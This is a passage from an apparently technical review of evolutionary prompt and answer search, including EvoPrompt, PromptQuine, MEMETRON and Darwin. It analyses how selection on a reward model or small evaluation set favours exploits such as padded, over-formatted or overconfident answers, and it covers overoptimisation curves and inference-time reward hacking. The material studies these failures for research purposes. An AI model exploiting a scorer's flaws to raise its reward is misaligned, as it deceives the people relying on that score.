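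That optimiser had access to the questions the model had answered correctly and incorrectly, so it could have copied them into the prompt. Three of 19 prompts overlapped with those questions. EvoPrompt's operator never receives the development questions, so it cannot copy them, but a prompt can still fit them by chance.

Scores from smaller samples have larger errors. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two versions of a system for checking whether evidence supports a claim both got 16 of 24 development examples right, but they differed by 8.34 points, or ten answers, on 120 held-out examples. In *BayesPO* (2026), a search guided by six examples more than halved its error measure on one task while test accuracy fell from 81% to 49%. The optimised prompt contained an overly specific rule about length. On a different task, the same method raised test accuracy from 10% to 63%, so even six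 examples can contain useful information. *MAGE* (2026) reports a fall from 62.4% to 34.0% after GEPA, an optimiser that uses written feedback, had tuned a prompt on 30 examples. The test set had only 50 questions, so the size of that fall is uncertain.

The gap is not always large. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026), prompts refined on 150 hospital notes gave nearly the same result on 150 others. But that result was how often different prompts agreed with each other, and prompts can agree on a wrong answer.

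A raw difference between development and test scores can also mislead, because one set may be harder. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) describes one task whose small training set was easier than its test set and another whose training set was harder. Comparing the gains on each set over the same starting prompt, as *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* does, removes much of this effect.

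Even a good score on held-out examples only shows that a prompt works on inputs of the same kind. *TextReg* (2026) uses the term "prompt distributional overfitting" for prompts that improve on their training data but transfer less well to different data. Such a prompt may work on new examples from the original source but fail on a harder or related task, as a bin-packing rule can fail when the item sizes change.

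### Prompts that need not be readable

Guo and colleagues count readable prompts among EvoPrompt's advantages. Readability also limits the search, because a language model asked for a better instruction normally writes sentences. PromptQuine, described in *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (Wang, Hu and Bing, 2025), avoids this limit by deleting tokens (words or pieces of words) at random instead of having a language model propose changes. The search starts with a prompt made of solved examples, copies it, and removes one to four tokens at a time. An earlier, simpler version cut a grammatical sentence down to "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer", which raised accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems from 81.5% to 86.7%.

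Wang and colleagues compared the methods on six classification tasks with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the task model:

| Method | How it makes prompts | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned examples, one per class | None | 69.6% |
| RLPrompt | Trains a model to choose arbitrary tokens | 67.5% |
| EvoPrompt | Language model edits instructions | 73.6% |
| Promptbreeder | Language model edits instructions | 75.8% |
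| PromptQuine, one example per class | Deletes random tokens | 77.5% |
| PromptQuine, four examples per class | Deletes random tokens | 81.3% |

Unlike EvoPrompt, *Promptbreeder* (2023) also evolves its mutation instructions. Each member of the population typically consists of two task prompts and a "mutation-prompt", the instruction for changing them. The slides by Tang and Miikkulainen show examples such as "Change this instruction to make it more fun". Selection can therefore favour a way of rewriting prompts along with the prompts it produces. This gives the search some control over how its mutation operator behaves, since Gurkan and colleagues found that the wording of a mutation instruction strongly affects the variety of programs a model writes.

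The table shows that a language model would be unlikely to write some effective prompts on its own. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) also supports this, using prompts found by automatic search over tokens. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens in these prompts never occur in the Pile, a very large collection of text.

It is harder to tell how much keeping prompts readable lowers their scores. With one example per class, PromptQuine leads Promptbreeder by 1.7 points on average and by only 0.2 on SST-2. It also had a much larger search, up to 10,000 prompts, while EvoPrompt's default settings produce about 100 new ones. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild Promptbreeder because its code was unavailable. PromptQuine edits examples, while EvoPrompt and Promptbreeder edit instructions, so they differ in more than readability. RLPrompt has still more freedom because it can use any token, but it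 scored lower than both EvoPrompt and Promptbreeder. PromptQuine's deletions at least start from meaningful text, and the surviving fragments often include the names of the classes.

During its search, PromptQuine scored prompts on only eight examples per class and rewarded confidence in the right label as well as correct answers. Wang and colleagues write that this scoring function "can still be exploited", either because the examples are few or because the function itself is imperfect. Before the final test, they therefore re-ranked the highest-scoring prompts from the whole search by accuracy on 200 examples. The winning prompts are strangely worded, but they gave more correct answers on separate test sets, so their wording is not evidence of an exploit.

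The evidence is less clear for a second task, rewriting restaurant reviews to reverse their sentiment. The search and the final test both used a score that multiplied automatic ratings for preserved content, sentiment and fluency. With GPT-2 as the task model, the score rose from 4.6 to 33.3. The sentiment rating rose from 18.9 to 86.3, but the content rating fell from 74.7 to 48.0. The gain in sentiment may be worth the loss of content, or it may reflect a weakness in the formula. Scoring new reviews with the same formula cannot show which explanation is right.

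Language models write fluent text by default, but a prompt can ask for something else. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) includes an instruction that asks a model for candidate prompts in which 65% to 90% of the tokens are gibberish. Fluent prompts can also be off topic. EvoPrompt's best prompt for Subj, which scored 77.60%, begins "Construct input-output pairs to demonstrate the subjectivity of reviews and opinions", which does not ask for a classification. For a task about humorous misspellings of film and band names, the best prompt was "Break down a math task into smaller sections and solve each one." An operator that favors normal sentences does not exclude such prompts, and would not exclude the newspaper's fluent but false summary either.

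## MEMETRON: combining answers to raise a reward model's score

EvoPrompt evolves one instruction for a whole task and usually scores it by counting correct answers. MEMETRON, which Nguyen and Tulabandhula introduced in June 2025, evolves the answer to a single question and starts over for the next one. Open-ended questions have no answer key, so MEMETRON scores answers with a *reward model*, a neural network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Developers commonly use reward models to train chatbots, but MEMETRON doesn't train the language model and uses the reward model only to choose among its answers.

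MEMETRON's name comes from *memetic algorithm*, a search that evolves a population and also improves each member separately before it competes with the others. A procedure called GENETRON evolves the population, and one called ANNETRON improves the individual members.

### A learned scorer

Most reward models read a question $x$ and an answer $y$ and return a single number $r(x,y)$. Developers train them on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the difference between two rewards determines how often people prefer the first answer:

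$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance.

PairRM, the reward model in MEMETRON's experiment, compares answers in pairs. When it ranks a larger group, it scores each answer relative to the others in that group. The score is only a proxy for answer quality, because PairRM can mispredict what people prefer, and people can prefer a worse answer.

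### GENETRON: tournaments and fusion

GENETRON samples $N$ answers from the language model and chooses parents by binary tournament. It draws two answers at random, and the one with the higher reward becomes a parent. With 16 answers, the best one wins 12.5% of random tournaments, the eighth-best wins 6.7% and the worst never wins. This rule uses only the ranking of the answers, so unlike FunSearch's rule, it does not depend on the units of the score.

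The language model then receives a fusion prompt, which contains the question, two parent answers and an instruction to combine them. If the question is how to remove a coffee stain from a cotton shirt, one parent might be to use cold water and white vinegar, and the other to soak the shirt in detergent and keep it out of the dryer. A fused answer could include all of this advice. The model writes several drafts from this prompt, and the draft with the highest reward becomes the child. This step is best-of-n applied to a crossover prompt, although Nguyen and Tulabandhula call it mutation.

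The $N$ highest-scoring answers from the entire history form the next population. If each answer keeps its score, this has the same effect as EvoPrompt's pooling of parents and children, because an answer that drops out of the top $N$ can never return.

### ANNETRON: refining one answer

ANNETRON uses simulated annealing, a search method named after the slow cooling of metal. It repeatedly revises one answer and sometimes accepts a worse version, which can allow the search to leave a dead end. At each step, the language model writes several revisions, and the one with the highest reward becomes the candidate $y^*$. If $\Delta r=r(x,y^*)-r(x,y_t)$ is its gain over the current answer, the rule should be

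$$P(\text{accept})=\begin{cases}1,&\Delta r\ge 0\\[2pt]\exp(\Delta r/T_t),&\Delta r<0\end{cases}\qquad T_{t+1}=\alpha T_t,\quad 0<\alpha<1$$

A revision that scores one point lower has a 61% chance of acceptance at a temperature of 2, and a 14% chance once the temperature has fallen to 0.5. The minus sign in the published formula, $\exp(-\Delta r/T_t)$, seems to be a mistake. When $\Delta r$ is negative, the formula gives a value above 1, so the program would accept every worse revision. ANNETRON returns the best answer it has accepted, so this mistake would affect only the path of the search and would not replace a good answer with a bad one.

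The refinement prompt describes the model as a professional writing assistant competing with an answer from "another AI model", although in the experiment the same model wrote both answers. The instructions are to check facts and logic, then write a "more accurate, coherent, and polished version" that is also concise and free of repetition. The full MEMETRON algorithm applies this process to every fused answer before choosing the next population.

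MEMETRON builds the fusion prompt from the question and two parents, and the refinement prompt from the question and one answer. Neither prompt contains a score, so both belong to level 1 of the four levels of score information. Outside the prompts, MEMETRON uses the reward model's scores to decide the tournaments, pick the best draft, compute the score difference for the acceptance rule, and rank the history to choose the survivors and the final answer.

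### The gains in the experiment

Nguyen and Tulabandhula tested MEMETRON with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an open model with three billion parameters, on 100 questions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended requests. The model wrote 16 answers to each question as the first generation, and three rounds of search brought the history to 64 answers. MEMETRON chose each fused answer from three drafts, then refined it for up to seven steps, with three drafts per step. During refinement, PairRM compared every draft with the fused answer as it was before the first step.

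PairRM then scored all 64 answers to each question. The table compares the last generation's average score with that of each earlier generation. The final column is corrected for running 100 tests at once.

| Earlier generation | Average gain of the last generation | Questions with a significant difference | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (starting answers) | 11.78 | 93 | 93 |
| Second | 4.60 | 78 | 73 |
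| Third | 1.96 | 33 | 15 |

About 61% of the total gain came in the first round. The tests probably overstate the certainty for individual questions, since they treat the answers in a generation as independent although many share parents. But a gain this large is unlikely to be due to chance, and MEMETRON clearly raises PairRM's score.

It is less clear how much fusion and refinement contributed, because selection alone raises the average score. If scores follow a bell curve, keeping the best of three independent drafts raises the average by about 0.85 standard deviations, even if the prompt does not improve the drafts. Nguyen and Tulabandhula write that MEMETRON outperforms best-of-16 by making better use of the same 16 answers. However, the algorithm can generate up to 384 more drafts per round, for a total of up to 1,168 answers per question including the original 16. A fair control would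 keep the best of that many independent answers, but the experiment did not include one.

MEMETRON's evaluation also lacks an independent check. PairRM both guided the search and measured the result, so the higher scores are not evidence of better answers. The mood classifier's scores in the experiment by Meyerson and colleagues were likewise not evidence of more positive sentences. AlpacaEval normally uses a separate language model as judge, but Nguyen and Tulabandhula used only its questions and report no judgments from that model or from people.

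The MEMETRON paper lists the analysis of reward models among the method's uses, because a search for high rewards can uncover answers that exploit a reward model's flaws. Someone has to examine the highest-scoring answers to find such exploits, and the paper reports no such examination in its experiment.

PairRM's input limit creates a possible flaw. The model card for LLM-Blender's pair ranker lists a maximum of 412 tokens per answer for the reward-model version, roughly 300 English words, while MEMETRON allowed answers of up to 4,098 tokens. With the standard settings, text past the limit could not affect the score. If the coffee-stain answer began with sound advice but recommended a chemical that ruins cotton after the limit, PairRM would give it the same reward as a version without the bad advice. An operator could produce such an answer without any information about the limit, and selection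 by PairRM's score would not favor the version without the bad advice.

### Length, polish and confidence

Reward models can favour long answers. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) compared groups of eight answers to the same question and found that reward correlated strongly with length, although the reward models were not very accurate at predicting which answer people preferred. The bias comes partly from the training data. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), the preferred answers in preference datasets are disproportionately long, so a model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality.

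Formatting can have a similar effect. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) examines biases towards simple features such as the number of paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold passages. Good answers can have these features, but a search can also add them without improving the answer's content.

Some reward models favour long answers and others favour short ones, as Fein, Lamparth and colleagues found in *One Bias After Another* (2026). For each school mathematics problem in their test, they prepared a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words on average). An older reward model based on DeBERTa, a language model that isn't designed to generate text, did no better than chance at ordinary lengths but often chose the correct answer once it was padded. Several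 newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this introduced the opposite bias.

LLM Blender's *PairRM* also carries the DeBERTa tag on its Hugging Face page, which makes it more similar to the older model, but this is weak evidence about its biases because Fein and colleagues did not test PairRM and the two models were trained differently. The correlation between reward and length also depends on which answers are compared. Across answers to many different questions, the older model's rewards had a rank correlation of 0.611 with length. Among 64 answers to the same AlpacaEval question, which is closer to the choice MEMETRON makes, the average strength of the correlation across the five reward models was only 0.10. A weak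 preference can still matter when a search selects on it repeatedly. When Fein and colleagues removed the part of each model's internal representation associated with length, the answers chosen by best-of-64 did better in a length-controlled comparison for four of the five models.

The bias towards confidence was more consistent. All five models scored a plain wrong answer above the same answer introduced by "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer was hedged in this way, their accuracy in choosing it over wrong answers fell by an average of 22.6%. For a question about the capital of Australia, such a model may score "The answer is Sydney" above "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Canberra". A revision that only deleted the hedge from a wrong answer would probably raise its reward.

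MEMETRON's prompts could produce several of these features without access to the reward. Merging two answers can easily produce a longer one, as in the coffee-stain example. The refinement prompt calls for polish and clear structure, and a model following it could also drop an answer's hedges. But the prompt also calls for accuracy and concision, which should limit padding. Nguyen and Tulabandhula do not report the length, formatting or confidence of the answers, so the net effect is unknown. Running PairRM on the pairs collected in *BiasReducer* (2026), in which people preferred the shorter or less heavily formatted answer, could show whether the scorer is biased toward length or formatting.

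A length penalty might not solve the problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that reward models rely on several correlated features, and that correcting one can shift optimisation towards another. If MEMETRON penalised word count, selection could favour short, overconfident answers instead.

### Darwin: a similar search with an outside judge

An older system, Darwin, shows what happens to such gains under a different judge. *Reward Steering with Evolutionary Heuristics for Decoding-time Alignment* (Hung, Majumder and colleagues, 2024) describes how Darwin mutates the user's request instead of the answer. A frozen language model rewrites the request in five ways, such as changing "How to make a cake?" to ask for a step-by-step guide, and answers each version. The mutation prompt contains no scores. A reward model scores every answer against the original request, and the requests that led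 to better-scoring answers become candidates for further mutation.

Darwin also applies selection while the model is still writing. Every 40 tokens, it replaces low-scoring unfinished answers with copies of high-scoring ones. Hung and colleagues also tested mutation and replacement separately. They combined mutation with ordinary best-of-n, and replacement with several answers to the unchanged request.

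For the independent check, a GPT-4 model judged the answers to 805 AlpacaEval questions against answers GPT-4 had written in advance. Language model judges can favour longer answers too, so AlpacaEval also reports a length-controlled win rate that reduces this effect. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The runs with three cycles generated about as many answers as best-of-15.

| Search | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length in characters |
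|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 26.0% | not given |
| Best-of-15 | 30.7% | 29.9% | 2,023 |
| Mutation and best-of-n, one cycle | 29.8% | 26.0% | 2,294 |
| Mutation and best-of-n, three cycles | 32.4% | 26.7% | 2,472 |
| Darwin, three cycles | 33.9% | 30.5% | 2,211 |

The best-of-15 result suggests that some gains on a reward model are not exploits. Selecting the highest-scoring of 15 ordinary answers raised both win rates by about four or five points, so this reward model identified answers that a different judge also preferred.

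After the length correction, mutation with best-of-n leads no search by less than one point instead of seven, and it falls behind best-of-15. Darwin's full method stays ahead of best-of-15, but its lead shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.6, too little to establish an advantage on 805 questions. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions that tests conversation, Darwin scored below best-of-15 with Llama-3 (8.40 against 8.67) and above it with Mistral-7B (8.24 against 7.91).

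Hung and colleagues found that mutated requests often ask for more information or step-by-step explanations, which makes the answers longer. They regard the extra detail as helpful and plan to examine whether length control favours short answers too much. Some users would want a longer guide to making a cake, for example. The figures don't distinguish useful detail from padding, but they show how an operator that hasn't seen the score can still push answers towards a feature that raises it.

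Another possible check is to score the answers with a second reward model. *W2S-AlignTree* (2025), which also searches over possible answers, uses two reward models as "gold" evaluators of its output. A second model can reveal errors peculiar to the one that guided the search, but it is less useful against a bias that both models learned from similar preference data.

Darwin's results also depended heavily on the quality of the reward model. Hung and colleagues replaced the eight-billion-parameter scorer with a two-billion-parameter one and ran one cycle with Llama-3. Darwin's length-controlled win rate fell to 21.2%, below both best-of-5 with the same small scorer (25.6%) and no search (26.0%). With Mistral-7B, Darwin again did worse than best-of-5 (17.9% against 20.9%) but slightly better than no search (17.1%).

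They attribute the loss to noisy guidance. Exploitation of the scorer could also cause it, because a search that selects more often has more chances to favour text that a weak scorer overrates. The small model may also be especially poor at judging unfinished answers, which it must do every 40 tokens in Darwin but never in best-of-5. Win rates alone can't distinguish these explanations. That would require comparing the win rates with the small model's own scores and reading the answers it scored highest.

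## How selection can favour exploits when the model never sees a score

FunSearch, EvoPrompt, MEMETRON and Darwin evolve different kinds of text, but none of them shows scores to the language model that writes the candidates. This arguably makes them safer than a search that trains a model on its own rewards. The model cannot tailor its output to a score it never receives. Its weights stay fixed, so an exploit found in one search does not change the model used in the next. The model also mostly writes text that resembles its training data, so it seldom produces the senseless programs that random changes do.

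These points are all true of the operator. Training is riskier because it makes a successful exploit more likely in every later answer. But the scores still determine which parents enter the next prompt, and that selection works the same way whether or not the prompt includes the scores.

### The Price equation

An equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe biological evolution separates the two steps. Give each candidate $i$ a trait value $z_i$, for instance 1 if it is an exploit and 0 if it is not. Let $w_i$ be the number of offspring it has, and let $\Delta z_i$ be the difference between its offspring's average trait value and its own. If a bar marks the average over the population, the average trait changes in one round by

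$$\bar w\,\Delta\bar z=\underbrace{\operatorname{Cov}(w_i,z_i)}_{\text{selection}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{E}(w_i\,\Delta z_i)}_{\text{transmission}}$$

The covariance is positive when exploits have more offspring than other candidates. The transmission term covers changes between parent and child, such as a rewrite that removes the flaw or introduces a new one.

Suppose one of four newspaper summaries is an exploit, the fluent but wrong sentence about an inspection of buses. It has two offspring, an honest summary also has two, and the other two have none. The average number of offspring is 1, and the selection term is +1/4. If the model copies the error into both children, the transmission term is zero and the share of exploits rises from a quarter to a half. If the model happens to correct the error in one child, the transmission term is −1/4 and the share stays at a quarter.

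Hiding the scores from the model can change only the transmission term in that round. The scores still determine $w_i$, so the covariance is as large as it would be if the prompt contained them. Hiding the scores therefore reduces exploits only to the extent that the model's rewrites tend to remove them or introduce fewer new ones.

Some designs also use scores in the transmission step, as MEMETRON does when it keeps only the draft with the highest reward. The child can then be more exploitative than a typical draft, even though the model's input included no reward. In a search with elitism, a surviving parent counts as its own offspring with $\Delta z_i=0$, so any exploit it contains carries over without being rewritten.

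The equation holds for any population, but it cannot be used to predict anything without the offspring numbers and the rate at which the operator preserves a flaw.

### A toy model of discovery and spread

The numbers in this model are invented for illustration. Suppose that each proposal has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being an exploit, independently of the others. The chance of at least one exploit in $m$ proposals is

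$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{2000}\right)^m$$

A model that almost always writes sensible text can still produce an exploit if the search samples it enough times. The chance of at least one exploit is about 10% for 200 proposals and 98% for 8,000. At the same rate, the roughly 100 new prompts of an EvoPrompt run would include an exploit about 5% of the time, and the 1,168 answers that MEMETRON can generate for one question would include one 44% of the time.

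To see how an exploit spreads, take a population of 40 candidates of which one is an exploit. In each round the program holds 40 binary tournaments, the rule by which MEMETRON chooses parents. The model writes one child from each winner, and the children replace the whole population. Assume that an exploit beats every honest candidate and that its child is also an exploit with probability $c$. If exploits make up a share $f$ of the population, a tournament contains none with probability $(1-f)^2$, so an exploit wins with probability $2f-f^2$. Ignoring new exploits, the expected share in the next round is

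$$f' = c\,(2f-f^2)$$

In the terms of the Price equation, selection adds $f-f^2$ and transmission subtracts $(1-c)(2f-f^2)$.

| Chance $c$ that a child keeps the exploit | Growth per round while rare | Share after seven rounds | Share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.0 times | 96% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 1.6 times | 42% | 75% |
| 0.6 | 1.2 times | 8% | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 times | 0.5% | 0% |

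Selection doubles a rare exploit's share, and rewriting then removes a fraction $1-c$ of it. The exploit spreads if $c$ is above one half and dies out otherwise. A lone exploit can also disappear by chance, because it may not enter any tournament. Even with $c=1$, it disappears in roughly one case in five.

The value of $c$ depends on the kind of exploit. A model asked to improve the bare list of ten words would probably turn it into a sentence, and might drop or change some of the words. The false statement about the buses is more likely to survive because it already reads well, and a model that isn't given the article has no basis for correcting it.

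Under elitism, a low $c$ no longer protects against the exploit. If the program pools parents with children and keeps the best 40, as EvoPrompt and MEMETRON do with their own populations, the exploit survives every round, and each of its children that is also an exploit adds to the number in the population. With $c=0.4$, the exploit that was dying out in the table fills the whole population by the seventh round. With $c=0$ it never spreads, but it stays at the top of the ranking and the program returns it at the end.

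Real scorers rarely meet these assumptions exactly. An exploit may only tie with good candidates, and an archive can confine it to one cell. Finding out how often exploits take over requires auditing real runs.

### How far best-of-n moves the output

Best-of-n is the simplest search that uses a frozen model that never sees a score. It is better understood mathematically than evolutionary search, and experiments on it directly test the safety argument.

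Researchers usually measure the strength of selection by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the distribution $\pi$ of the returned answers with the distribution $\pi_0$ of the model's ordinary answers:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

It is zero if selection changes nothing. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. To find its value for best-of-n, rank the ordinary answers by score from $v=0$ (lowest) to $v=1$ (highest). The best of n draws has density $nv^{n-1}$ on this scale, which gives

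$$\int_0^1 nv^{n-1}\log\!\left(nv^{n-1}\right)dv=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

For n = 16 this is 1.84 nats. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. The true divergence is smaller when the model often gives the same answer. If a model has only two equally likely answers, the divergence cannot exceed 0.69 nats, however many draws it makes.

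The density $nv^{n-1}$ never exceeds n, so best-of-n cannot make any answer more than n times as likely as before. If an exploit has a probability of 1 in 2,000, best-of-16 returns it at most 0.8% of the time, so keeping n small gives real protection against rare exploits.

Repeated small steps can take an evolutionary search further. In the toy model with $c=1$, each tournament compares only two candidates, yet after seven rounds the share of exploits is $1-(1-f)^{128}$, the same as for best-of-128. Rewriting can take the search further still. Best-of-n draws every candidate from one fixed prompt, but an evolutionary search puts selected parents into the next prompt, so the model starts to write answers it would hardly ever have given to the original request. The limit set by n applies to independent draws, so it does not apply to an evolutionary search, even though the weights are frozen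 in both.

### The overoptimisation curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports experiments in which stronger selection on a reward model eventually made the answers worse. Human judgments were too expensive for the many measurements needed, so the researchers replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters. The gold model labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers used 90,000 of these pairs to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The proxies then chose among answers from GPT-3 models, and the gold model scored the chosen answers.

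As n increased, the gold score rose, reached a peak and fell, while the proxy's score continued to rise. With $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the gold score followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes how fast selection improves the answers at first, and $\beta$ how quickly the improvement erodes. The gain peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$. With the invented values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, it is 0.90 for best-of-16, peaks at 1.00 at about n = 150 and falls to 0.66 at n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the equation from data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they tested it on runs up to n = 60,000.

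The decline happened even though the model that wrote these answers was given no scores, had fixed weights and produced only its ordinary text. This is strong evidence that those three properties are not enough to prevent overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues also trained models on the proxy's reward by reinforcement learning. At equal proxy scores, the gold scores of the two methods looked broadly similar, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Frozen weights therefore brought no clear advantage within a single optimisation, although they do stop an exploit from carrying over to later tasks.

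Proxy size mattered a great deal, and larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The size of the model that wrote the answers had little effect on where the decline began, although Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes. Their gold standard was itself a reward model, so the experiment could not detect flaws it shares with its proxies, or cases where it misjudges what people want.

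### When selection on a proxy lowers quality

An imperfect score does not always lead to a decline. Suppose the proxy score $\hat X$ is the true quality $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, and both follow a normal distribution with an average of zero. Gao and colleagues give the expected quality of an answer with score $\hat x$, which in this case is

$$\operatorname{E}[X\mid\hat X=\hat x]=\hat x\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

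If quality and error have equal variance, an answer that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. The highest-scoring answer is still the best choice, and more draws still improve the result, so ordinary measurement noise of this kind cannot explain a falling gold score.

Gao and colleagues mainly blame a relation between score and quality that stops holding at the extremes. For example, a reward model that has learned to prefer length keeps giving longer answers higher scores after the added length has stopped helping. They distinguish this from a model deliberately manipulating the proxy, which they thought their systems could not do. Withholding scores from the model makes manipulation harder, but it doesn't stop a scorer from overrating long answers.

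Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, for best-of-n and a wider class of selection rules, average true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

One of their rules, soft best-of-n, shows what decides the direction. It draws n answers and picks one at random, with odds that favour high scores more strongly as a parameter $\lambda$ grows. If $u$ is the rank of an answer by proxy score and $r(u)$ its true quality, the turning point occurs where

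$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\operatorname{E}[r(u)]=\operatorname{Cov}\big(r(u),u\big)=0$$

This has the same form as the selection term in the Price equation, with true quality as the trait. The covariance is taken only over the answers that selection currently favours. A scorer can agree with people on most ordinary answers and still give scores that covary negatively with true quality among the few answers competing for the top place. So a high average correlation in a validation test is weak evidence that strong selection is safe.

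A second toy model shows how few exploits it takes. Let an honest answer's quality equal its rank between 0 and 1, and let exploits have a quality of 0 and outscore every honest answer. If $\varepsilon$ is the exploits' share of the model's ordinary answers, the average quality of best-of-n is

$$\frac{n}{n+1}(1-\varepsilon)^{n+1}$$

| Draws | Average quality with 5% exploits | With 1 exploit in 2,000 |
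|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| 44 | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| 8,000 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

When 5% of draws are exploits, quality peaks at four draws, and best-of-16 is worse than no selection. When 1 draw in 2,000 is an exploit, quality peaks at 44 draws, and selection becomes harmful after about 1,400. A user who tested the scorer on 100 ordinary answers would probably find no exploit in the second case, and so would have no warning that quality would decline.

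Khalaf and colleagues ran a similar test on 60,000 answers to a summarisation request. They kept the proxy equal to the true reward except among the highest-scoring answers, where they made the true reward fall as the proxy rose. When this reversal affected the top 5% of answers, a well-chosen $\lambda$ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n with about 50 or more draws. Their method, HedgeTune, finds the right strength of selection from a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. The true scores require an independent check at least once, so a search with only its own scorer cannot use the method.

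### Heavy-tailed errors

Even when errors are independent of quality, their distribution affects which answers score highest. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed, meaning very large ones are extremely rare. An answer with an exceptional score therefore usually has both high quality and a lucky error. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, enormous errors are still rare but much more common. The highest score then usually comes from one huge error, and the answer that received it is on average no better than a random one.

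*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses how errors in the reward affect reinforcement learning with a penalty on divergence from the original model. If the errors are light-tailed, the best policies reach arbitrarily high true quality as the penalty is relaxed, but if they are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model. This can happen even when the divergence is small, because a policy can obtain a huge average reward by very rarely giving an answer whose reward is vastly too high.

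Kwa and colleagues also searched for extreme rewards in existing reward models and found results consistent with light-tailed errors. That is reassuring for a search like MEMETRON, at least for independent errors. It is less relevant to scorers made of ordinary code, where a few errors at the top of the ranking, like the perfect result for GenProg's empty list, have much the same effect as a heavy tail.

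### How much selection a scorer can support

A scorer trained on more data should withstand more selection. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the benefit. They consider answers whose quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a selection rule based on $M$ comparisons between pairs of answers. The gain in true quality from a divergence of $K$ is at most

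$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Best-of-16 has a divergence of at most 1.84, so it can gain no more than 1.92 standard deviations. A perfect scorer would gain 1.77, so the limit is fairly tight.

Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, the limit stops rising. If $p$ were 0.001, 300,000 comparisons would support about 6.4 nats, which best-of-n reaches at roughly 1,600 draws. Further selection could raise the score but not the limit on quality, because the data contain no information to support a higher limit. The formula gives only an upper limit, so it doesn't imply that quality falls beyond this point.

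They tested the dependence on data with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They used the proxies to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. As the number of comparisons $M$ grew from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold score of the smallest proxy closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, with an $R^2$ of 0.992. A fit to $\log M$ gave 0.990, and a linear fit in $M$ gave only 0.571. The data therefore firmly support slow growth, but for that proxy they don't determine its exact form. Under the square-root formula, 500 times as many comparisons increase the data-dependent term by only 40%.

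Aouad and colleagues used the gold score to find the number of draws at which each peak occurred. Without an independent check, someone running a search could not tell when to stop, and the search's own rising score would seem like a reason to continue.

### Operators that stay close to their parents

The rest of the safety argument is that a language model's tendencies keep the search among sensible candidates. Two 2026 studies measured such tendencies, but neither looked for exploits.

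Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, ran the same evolutionary search with 15 frozen models on eight tasks. The tasks were two route-planning problems, two sets of instructions (one for summarising text and one for simplifying it), two equations to recover from data and two bin-packing problems. Each search produced ten new candidates in each of 30 generations. The researchers ran every combination of model and task twice, which produced about 72,000 candidates. The program chose parents from the best fifth of the population, with probability proportional to their scores.

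A model's ability to solve a task without any search explained about 10% of the variation in final scores. The share of generations that improved on the best score so far explained about 20%, and the novelty of a model's candidates explained almost none. Mistral-24B-Instruct's average score rose from 42.8 without search to 81.6 after it, overtaking GPT-4o, which rose from 53.3 to 77.4.

Models did well when their offspring often scored higher than the parents. Models whose offspring differed greatly from the parents did worse, mostly because those offspring were improvements less often. Zhang and colleagues then took two models with similar scores without search, one that did well in search and one that rarely improved on the parents, and replaced some of the first model's offspring with the second's. Final scores fell sharply on route planning with 60 cities and on bin packing, and less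 consistently on instructions for summaries.

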